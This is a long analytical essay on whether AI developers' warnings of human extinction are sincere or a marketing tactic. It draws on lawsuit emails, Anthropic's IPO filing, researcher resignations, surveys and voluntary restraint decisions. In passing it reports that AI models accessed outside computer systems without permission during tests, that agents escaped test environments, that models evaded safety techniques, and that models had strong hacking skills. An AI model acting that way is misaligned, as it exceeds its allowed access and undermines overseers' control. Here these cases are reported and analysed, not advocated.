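In May, Altman emailed Musk looking for support. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of correspondence made public through the lawsuit between the two men. Musk already feared AI, so Altman could have been confiding in him or trying to win him over,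 and the wording probably doesn't show which.

Fear of AI helped OpenAI raise money. Musk gave it $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He has since said OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough. One commenter on the emails accepts this and thinks OpenAI wouldn't have launched without Musk. Another suspects Musk would have found a reason to step in whatever Page had said, because people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they would do it better than anyone else.

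Expressing fear of AI also attracts staff. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* argues that OpenAI once hired many talented people because it was a nonprofit, and that Anthropic now does the same by publicly saying what appeals to effective altruists and rationalists, two communities where worry about AI is common. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation Evan Hubinger backed in September 2026, had joined Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety.

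The marketing hypothesis is probably strongest when the warnings are aimed at donors and engineers. Most customers don't want to hear that a product might kill them, but a frightened donor or engineer may choose the developer that seems to share the fear. This works only if the donors and engineers are sincerely afraid, and the engineers then become the company's staff. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, found dread "a dominant theme" inside Anthropic. He felt like a food writer visiting a fashionable restaurant where the kitchen staff would only discuss food poisoning. Even a company that warned of extinction purely to recruit would end up with many employees whose own warnings were sincere.

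### Quieter, then louder

Lovely thinks the founders talked less about the danger as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer that he didn't expect humanity to die out, and the most specific downside he mentioned in a September 2024 essay was change in the job market. A month later Dario Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how good the world could become, partly to correct his reputation as a "doomer". Anthropic was raising money at the time, and a company that used fear to attract investors would have chosen a different subject.

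Lovely thinks the decline happened because investors, lawyers and regulators put pressure on the founders, and because most of the industry came to fear regulation more than it needed attention. He acknowledges that their views may also have changed as they watched the technology develop. The decline wasn't steady. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, when ChatGPT was already a huge commercial success.

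The trend has since reversed, at least at Anthropic. In June 2026 the company called for a mechanism that would make a pause possible. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was about to sell shares to the public. Between 2024 and 2026, the warnings and the money grew together, as the marketing hypothesis predicts.

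The systems also became far more capable in those two years, and four of Anthropic's models got into other organizations' computer systems without permission during tests. That alone would have made a sincere executive sound more worried in 2026 than in 2024. Comparing years can't separate the two explanations, so it's more useful to compare what the same people told different audiences within a few weeks.

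### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration document called an S-1, which includes a list of things that could go wrong. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. According to Ortutay, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems built or run without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that the risk was greatest if people misused the systems or turned them into weapons, or if the systems replicated or had a great deal of autonomy.

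Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, or about 28%. SpaceX, which also competes in AI, had 38 out of more than 250, or at most 15%. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. The page count exaggerates Anthropic's focus on extinction, because the risk factors also cover its dispute with the Pentagon and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

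Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had quoted the same phrase from a draft four weeks earlier, so the warning wasn't a late addition. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) adds in its summary that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company acknowledged concern about existential risk even "within our organization".

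That last phrase is mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the whole document plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary, and tries to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

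The wording supports this. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in four could both sign the sentence about existential risks. The condition about safeguards also makes the danger sound like the result of carelessness, whereas Hubinger had said that Anthropic itself had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. The wording is flat partly because a risk factor is supposed to describe a threat to the investment, which is why Anthropic lists "reputational harm" among the consequences of losing control of its models.

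Anthropic had more freedom in the video it made to promote the sale. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), Amodei told investors in the video that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". He added that the company had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business. This was in November, two months after he told the public that AI might soon be able to seize the internet. If fear sold shares, he would be expected to give investors the more alarming message. A defender of the marketing hypothesis could reply that investors read the news too, so Amodei no longer needed to frighten them himself.

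Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, pricing the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day 17% above that price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The warnings clearly didn't put investors off, but the strong demand doesn't mean that the warnings attracted any.

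### Why a listed risk is weak evidence

The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by talking about extinction, because naming the danger was part of its brand. A prospectus, the part of the S-1 meant for investors, is different because the company is legally liable for what it tells them. But this liability mostly deters companies from understating risks, not from overstating them.

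Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Buyers who still own the shares can claim roughly the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares were worth when they sued.

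Suppose Anthropic had left out every mention of catastrophe. One of its models then causes a disaster that kills thousands, governments shut down its products, and the shares fall from $83 to $50. The buyers' lawyers would cite Hubinger's post in court and could ask for up to $33 a share. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, lists 825 million shares, so the total could reach about $27 billion. This legal risk comes only from disasters that shareholders survive, because extinction would leave nobody to bring a suit.

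The warning takes only a few lines of text, and it may not even lower the share price, because fear of extinction gives investors, like employees, no reason to prefer cash to shares. A careful lawyer would therefore tell Anthropic to include it whatever the company's leaders believed.

As an invented example, suppose that 95% of sincere companies in Anthropic's position would list the risk, and 80% of insincere ones would too. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the company is sincere would become only 54% confident on seeing the risk listed, but would drop to 20% on seeing it left out, because a company that warns of extinction elsewhere but not where it is liable for what it says is probably insincere.

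A flat denial would reveal still more. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that an opinion in a registration statement counts as untrue if the speaker doesn't sincerely hold it. Executives who told investors there that they saw no risk of extinction, while telling friends they did, could be sued if one of those friends produced a message. A company that made such a denial anyway would be giving fairly good evidence that its leaders weren't worried.

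SpaceX may have come closest so far to leaving a public warning about AI out of what it told investors. It went public in June 2026 under Musk, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade. If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to go so far in warning investors, then SpaceX told investors something milder than what Musk tells the public. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its lawyers may have considered AI a smaller part of its risk.

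OpenAI would be a better comparison, but it submitted its preliminary paperwork confidentially in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), so outsiders can't compare its wording with Anthropic's until it publishes a prospectus. Altman has sounded both more frightened and more cheerful than Amodei over the years, which makes it harder to guess what he will tell investors.

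Anthropic's more specific admissions were harder to make than the sentence about humanity, because a nervous customer could act on them. Nolan reports that the company described its models as better than before at getting round some safety techniques, and said its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. But Anthropic didn't have a free choice here either, because courts have found it misleading for companies to present a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. These admissions are better evidence that the danger is real than that Anthropic's leaders are sincere about it.

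### Private messages and sworn testimony

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public years of the founders' emails and text messages, as well as a diary. The case went to a three-week trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May the jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether the founders had been honest with him.

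OpenAI's founders often expressed fear in the messages. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals humans in all areas. They told Musk it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become the dictator. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes them telling Musk he had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political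 goals.

Most of this is fear that the wrong person will control AI. Much less of it is fear that AI will kill everyone, which is the danger the public warnings mostly concern. Still, the founders were arguing in private about an enormous danger from a technology that didn't exist yet, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies invented the danger for their customers.

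However, the founders did have an audience in each other. "Honest Thoughts" was part of a negotiation over who would run the company, and an appeal to humanity's future is a useful argument against a rival's demand for control. Altman's testimony has the same weakness. He told the court that the founders felt no single person should control AGI, and he gave the same reason for refusing control to the man suing him.

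Of the writing in the case, Brockman's journal comes closest to having no audience, and its famous passages are about money. In September 2017 he saw a chance to get free of Musk and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". Fortune (2026) calls the notes the most damaging evidence for Musk's claim that the founders had lied to him. After a meeting that November, Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

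Questioned under oath before the trial, Brockman said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but that "it definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). At the trial, he put his stake at almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Admitting that the money mattered was against his own interest, so it's much more believable than a profession of good intentions would have been.

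Some of the talk about money was about paying for computing. OpenAI says its founders realized by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for it, and has published emails to support that account. O'Brien (2026) points out in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that Musk and Altman agreed on that much. Someone who feared AI and thought a careful developer had to win would also have wanted billions for the company, but that fear would not have led him to want a billion for himself.

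Musk's lawyers picked the passages that made Brockman look greedy, so those passages don't show that he worried only about money when he was alone. OPB describes OpenAI's lawyers picking messages that made Musk look hungry for power. Neither side had much reason to read out an ordinary entry about being scared. But Musk's side had a strong reason to look for proof that the founders had faked their fear to get his money, and they could search private messages going back to 2015. The best evidence they seem to have found concerns personal wealth and the promise to remain a nonprofit. The apparent lack of proof that the fear was faked is modest evidence that it was real.

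The trial was a poor test of whether the founders would defend their warnings about extinction under oath, because the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, did not allow testimony on the subject. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that "we all could die as a result of artificial intelligence", she stopped him, according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that she found it ironic that Musk had a company in the same field despite these risks, and said that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

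Lovely also asked an anonymous employee of a leading developer whether the founders took extinction seriously. The employee said they had discussed it at length with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings" and that the concern was usually genuine. The employee has some reason to defend the people they work for, but the answer is consistent with the emails.

### What officials hear

Critics say the warnings do fade in one private setting, meetings with government officials. Samin alleges that Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, talks about alignment in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk in these meetings. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a similar accusation, that Anthropic worked against independent agencies, mandatory safety plans and enforcement before any harm occurs while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight.

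If this is true, it hurts Anthropic's reputation, but it also weakens part of the marketing hypothesis. A company that used fear to obtain rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford would give its most frightening warnings to policymakers. The record on legislation doesn't fit that strategy very well either. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

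The same opposition is hard to explain if the warnings are sincere. In his first pitch to Musk, Altman had promised that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation". Someone who believes a technology may kill everyone should usually want binding rules on it, unless the particular bill is bad. Kayser-Bril's version of the hypothesis, that the companies use fear to get voluntary rules and put off binding ones, fits this opposition best.

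Neither critic provides a transcript of a meeting, and both were already hostile to Anthropic. But the claim is easier to check than most claims about sincerity, because the officials know what the lobbyists told them. Samin advises readers to ask the officials, and a legislative committee could also ask for notes from the meetings.

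## What have employees given up to act on their concern?

Some employees have put their own money or careers at risk, which is harder to fake than frankness in a private meeting, where speaking up risks little. Among those for whom the amount is public, Daniel Kokotajlo probably risked the most when he left OpenAI in April 2024.

### Paying for the freedom to criticize

Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI since 2022. He put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, and he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. When he resigned, OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement that barred him from ever criticizing the company and required him to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares, which The New York Times valued at about $1.7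 million, made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

Kokotajlo's decision to risk the money for the freedom to speak is a cleaner test than a resignation. He had already left OpenAI, so his choice couldn't affect how fast it worked or who replaced him, and the race justification didn't apply. An unworried person would have had little use for that freedom, unless they hoped to make a career as a critic.

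In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and had his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it wouldn't cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo therefore lost nothing. His refusal is still strong evidence, because its strength depends on what he expected to lose at the time. Even if he thought OpenAI was only 50% likely to take the shares, his expected loss was about $850,000.

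A worried researcher who signed OpenAI's non-disparagement terms couldn't criticize the company or say why they couldn't, so the silence of people who left before May 2024 is very weak evidence that they weren't worried. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

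### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose warning Evan Hubinger backed, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

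*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the researcher as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He also denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, saying that many executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and were more frightened in private.

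Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, or became his to keep. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been there for four months and needed to stay for six. The value of the shares isn't publicly known, so the size of the sacrifice is hard to judge. To use invented figures, if Anthropic had promised him $4 million in shares spread evenly over four years, he would have given up $500,000 by leaving in September instead of November. The other $3.5 million would have been pay for another three and a half years of work, and a rival developer might have matched it. But The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon said he was leaving the industry, so his largest loss may be future pay.

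He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. Although those shares might let him gain from damaging Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, he attacked OpenAI just as publicly, and the slowdown he wanted would probably lower the value of both companies. Former employees can remain financially tied to a developer for years. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiles a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of shares that he considers overvalued.

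Critics said Coxon hadn't been at Anthropic long enough to judge it. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he had joined in July, which would make it about two months. This objection is more about his knowledge than his sincerity, although a new employee does have less to lose by leaving. Coxon told Axios that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to, but that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Someone making up a story for attention would probably have claimed to have seen misconduct.

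Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, and paddo counted 169 million views of the first one by 13 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million views for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma got about 1 million views when he resigned in February 2026 from leading a safeguards research team at Anthropic and warned that the world was "in peril". Lichtenberg thinks the public was more willing to listen by September because it had turned against data centres. He also points out that a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it's true, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

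Some sceptics thought the publicity was suspiciously well organized. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. Coxon clearly wanted attention, but so would anyone who thought that humanity was in danger and that most people hadn't noticed.

Two months later Coxon told an audience at Stanford that the companies offered only "lip service" to slowing down, to prevent a mass exodus of staff. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that Coxon felt he was still "shouting into the wind". His accusation depends on the companies' employees being sincere, since executives wouldn't need to placate people who were only pretending to worry.

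### Leaving with less to lose

Geoffrey Hinton had much less money at stake when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75, and Google had bought his start-up for $44 million about a decade earlier. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, but also that he was getting too old for technical work. Many people retire at 75 without being worried about AI, so his resignation alone is weak evidence of concern.

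Hinton's statements after leaving Google are better evidence of sincerity than his departure. He had spent his career developing the neural networks on which modern AI is based, and he told The New York Times that part of him now regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Scientists rarely gain anything by expressing regret about the work that made them famous. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly, so he doesn't seem to have left over a grudge.

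### Speaking out and staying

Colleagues had mostly responded to earlier resignations with silence. This time, Hubinger replied publicly to Coxon's post about what insiders believed 83 minutes after it went up, based on the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but wasn't clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

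Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

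All this happened weeks before Anthropic's share sale, when lawyers usually want staff to say as little as possible about the company. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall describes Hubinger's reply as something no public relations team would have approved. But a fall in the share price would probably have cost an individual employee little. If a post cut a $2 trillion valuation by 0.5%, shareholders would lose $10 billion in total, but an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $25,000.

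The greater danger was what Anthropic might do in response. An employee who lost their job that week could have forfeited any unvested shares and their influence over the safety work. California's law on frontier developers, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within their company, but not those who post about them on X.

The post turned out to be only modestly risky. paddo reports that Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Hubinger couldn't have been certain of that reaction when he posted, but he knew that people at Anthropic often talked about extinction. The same post would probably have been riskier for an employee of Meta or Nvidia.

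Hubinger, the head of Alignment Science, was the first senior colleague to take the risk. His reply is better evidence than many of those that followed, because agreeing was safer once he had spoken. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote the next day that the view was common among peers there and at Google DeepMind, Wang's previous employer. Nine people expressed the view in three days, but their statements aren't nine independent tests, because each made it easier for the next person to speak.

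The most valuable part of Hubinger's post may be his admission that Anthropic had no plan. His job is to help find one, as Zeteo pointed out, so he was partly reporting his own lack of success, which people rarely do when they want to advertise a product or themselves.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a one-percentage-point better chance of survival, and that he expected many colleagues in the industry to feel the same. Zeteo asked whether they would still do it once the share sale had made them rich.

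This is a version of the costly magic button, so hypothetical bias applies. But even if Thomas means what he says, it doesn't follow that he should resign. Suppose his shares are worth $5 million and he would lose the same amount by leaving. At the rate he named, he should leave only if his own work added at least a percentage point to the risk of extinction, and hardly any engineer's work does. He should also be willing to pay $500 to reduce the risk by one in a million, so he could be tested on much less than his whole fortune. After the sale, he and his colleagues could show they were sincere by paying for safety work that they believed reduced the risk by at least that much per dollar.

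An employee who speaks out and stays gives up less than one who leaves, and still benefits if the company does well. But nobody can dismiss them as a bitter former employee, and they can describe what their colleagues believe now. Inside confirmation made Coxon's claim about private fears much harder to doubt.

### Are they typical?

People who resign or post about extinction may not be representative of AI researchers. AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of the field. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those it had contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as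 extinction.

The answers depend a good deal on the exact wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked about the same outcomes resulting from humans' inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so this figure should have been the lower of the two. The gap suggests that many of the researchers were guessing, though it doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves, because different groups answered the two questions.

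Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% in the 2022 survey, which had the same two medians. However, Hubinger meant extinction within ten years, while the survey question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so his estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the typical researcher's. The surveys are also old by the standards of the field, and researchers may have become more worried since 2023.

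*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. About 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% also agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Someone can take a danger seriously and still think others exaggerate it. The groups differed more on the second statement. The table shows their average agreement with each statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

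| Group | Researchers should be concerned | Risks are overstated |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | 4.71 | 1.57 |
| Academics | 3.95 | 3.27 |
| Industry engineers and researchers | 3.71 | 3.57 |

In Field's survey, people in industry were, if anything, the least worried, and 36% of them wanted developers to build more powerful systems as fast as possible. But only 18 respondents worked in industry, so that 36% is five or six people, and they didn't necessarily work for frontier developers. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme on AI risk.

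The least worried respondents also tended to know the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them.

None of this tests Marks's claim about frontier developers, and no survey of their staff's p(doom) seems to be public. The nearest substitute is the Pacing the Frontier statement, which more than 1,300 employees had signed by September. It shows that Coxon and Hubinger weren't alone in wanting the means to slow down, but it didn't ask signatories for a probability of extinction or count the employees who disagreed. Anthropic's reputation for safety also affects who works there, and so who a survey would reach.

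### Why people leave and why they stay

People may leave an AI company out of sincere fear, but some leave because they have a better offer, want to start a company, have fallen out with their boss, or have made enough money to retire. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably kept their vested shares after years of work. What people did after leaving can help to separate these motives.

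| Person | Left | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Retired and warned the public |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic to work on alignment |
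| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Said he hoped to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Left the industry and called for a slowdown |

Sutskever and Leike may be as frightened as Coxon, but both went on to work for companies trying to build very powerful AI. Their departures are better evidence of distrust in OpenAI than of a willingness to give up a career in AI. Sharma's departure is harder to interpret. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore describes the letter as full of poetry, and studying poetry would pay less than running a safeguards team. But Sharma may also have left because of being tired of the old career.

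Coxon had more reason to resign than Hubinger or Marks, even if all three share the same beliefs and values, because his work made models more capable, while theirs is meant to make AI safe. A safety researcher who resigns has usually lost faith that the company will act on their work. Leike made roughly this complaint when he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI.

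Some worried people join AI companies rather than leave them. The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. According to Axios, Christiano expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if developers build it before alignment methods become more reliable. Coxon himself didn't treat leaving as the only honest choice. His posts urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions", and at Stanford he told technically minded students that they had about a year left to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

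Employees who stay at an AI company may worry less on average than those who leave, but resignations would produce this pattern even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are very worried, and each year 20% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave. After three years without any new hires, 154 of the remaining 664 are very worried, so their share has fallen from 30% to 23%. A survey would find less worry among the staff, but only because the worried employees left at a higher rate. Even so, most of those who left weren't very worried, because there were more of the others at the start.

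If this effect were the strongest, the longest-serving employees, many of whom are presumably senior, should be the calmest. But Marks says the senior people are the most worried. They may have seen more than the others, or the people who joined early may have been unusually worried from the start. A company could find out by anonymously asking all employees for their p(doom) when they join, once a year after that, and when they leave.

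## What have companies and their founders given up of their own accord?

The leaders of a frontier developer can give up far more money than an employee can, because they decide whether to delay a product or turn down a customer. But most of that money belongs to other shareholders. If a chief executive who owns 2% of a company makes a decision that costs it $1 billion, the executive loses $20 million and the other shareholders lose the rest. The size of a company's sacrifice therefore overstates what its leaders personally gave up.

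The acts in the table cost money or position, and no law or earlier promise clearly required them.

| When | What the company did | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic held back its first chatbot | A race between developers |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks |
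| July and September 2026 | OpenAI paused training | AI agents escaping their test environments |
| October 2026 | Moonshot released a model trained without cyberattack material | Cyberattacks |

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the team was in awe of it, but Dario Amodei worried that releasing it could set off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems, and chose to keep testing it privately. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

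Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in 2026 that it was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, but that the world had probably gained a few months.

As with Daniel Kokotajlo's shares, the strength of the evidence depends on what Amodei expected to lose at the time. ChatGPT's success surprised almost everyone, including OpenAI, so he probably didn't expect a loss that large. If he saw a 5% chance that an early launch would be worth $10 billion to Anthropic, he was giving up $500 million on average, which was still a great deal of money for a company of 50 people.

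The usual commercial explanation is that caution is good for Anthropic's brand. Jack Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money", and Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* says its reputation for safety helps it win over big businesses. This explains Anthropic's later conduct better than it explains the decision to hold Claude back in 2022. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Claude then, so the delay brought little publicity. A more plausible selfish motive is a small company's fear of ruining its name with a chatbot that insulted people or made things up.

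Anthropic also held Claude back only until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei said that the arms race had then begun and Anthropic could release its own model. That is consistent with a sincere fear of starting a race, but it doesn't show a willingness to stay out of one. Some people in the field suspect that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude and hurried ChatGPT out as a result. If they are right, the delay achieved little, but it is still evidence of what Amodei wanted.

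The 2023 CSET paper on costly signals praised the delay. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, it said Anthropic had shown a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to spur. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. According to a New York Times account that Futurism summarizes, Sam Altman reprimanded her and said in an email that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation.

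The Decoder reports that Altman then allegedly tried to have Toner removed and gave some directors a false impression of what others had said about her. The directors lost trust in him when they compared accounts, and dismissed him in November 2023. He was back within five days. Altman described his approach as "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

Toner's praise is more credible than most because it favoured a rival of the company she helped to govern. But Altman's reaction is evidence against treating the delay as a pure sacrifice. He evidently thought a reputation for restraint could influence regulators, and if he was right, companies have a business reason to seek one.

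### Models that were too good at hacking

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it didn't intend to release. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic considered the model its most capable yet and judged its hacking skills too dangerous for general use. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes the project as an initiative of more than $100 million.

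The decision brought Anthropic a great deal of attention. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. But Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that cybersecurity specialists were calmer, and that some thought the response was overblown. Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

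Most of the evidence suggests that the danger was real. Had Anthropic invented it, the restriction would have been little more than a publicity stunt. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model improved on earlier ones, significantly so in simulated attacks that take many steps. In its June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting software flaws was real and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice, because Glasswing's partners had found a great many but had also spent far more money looking.

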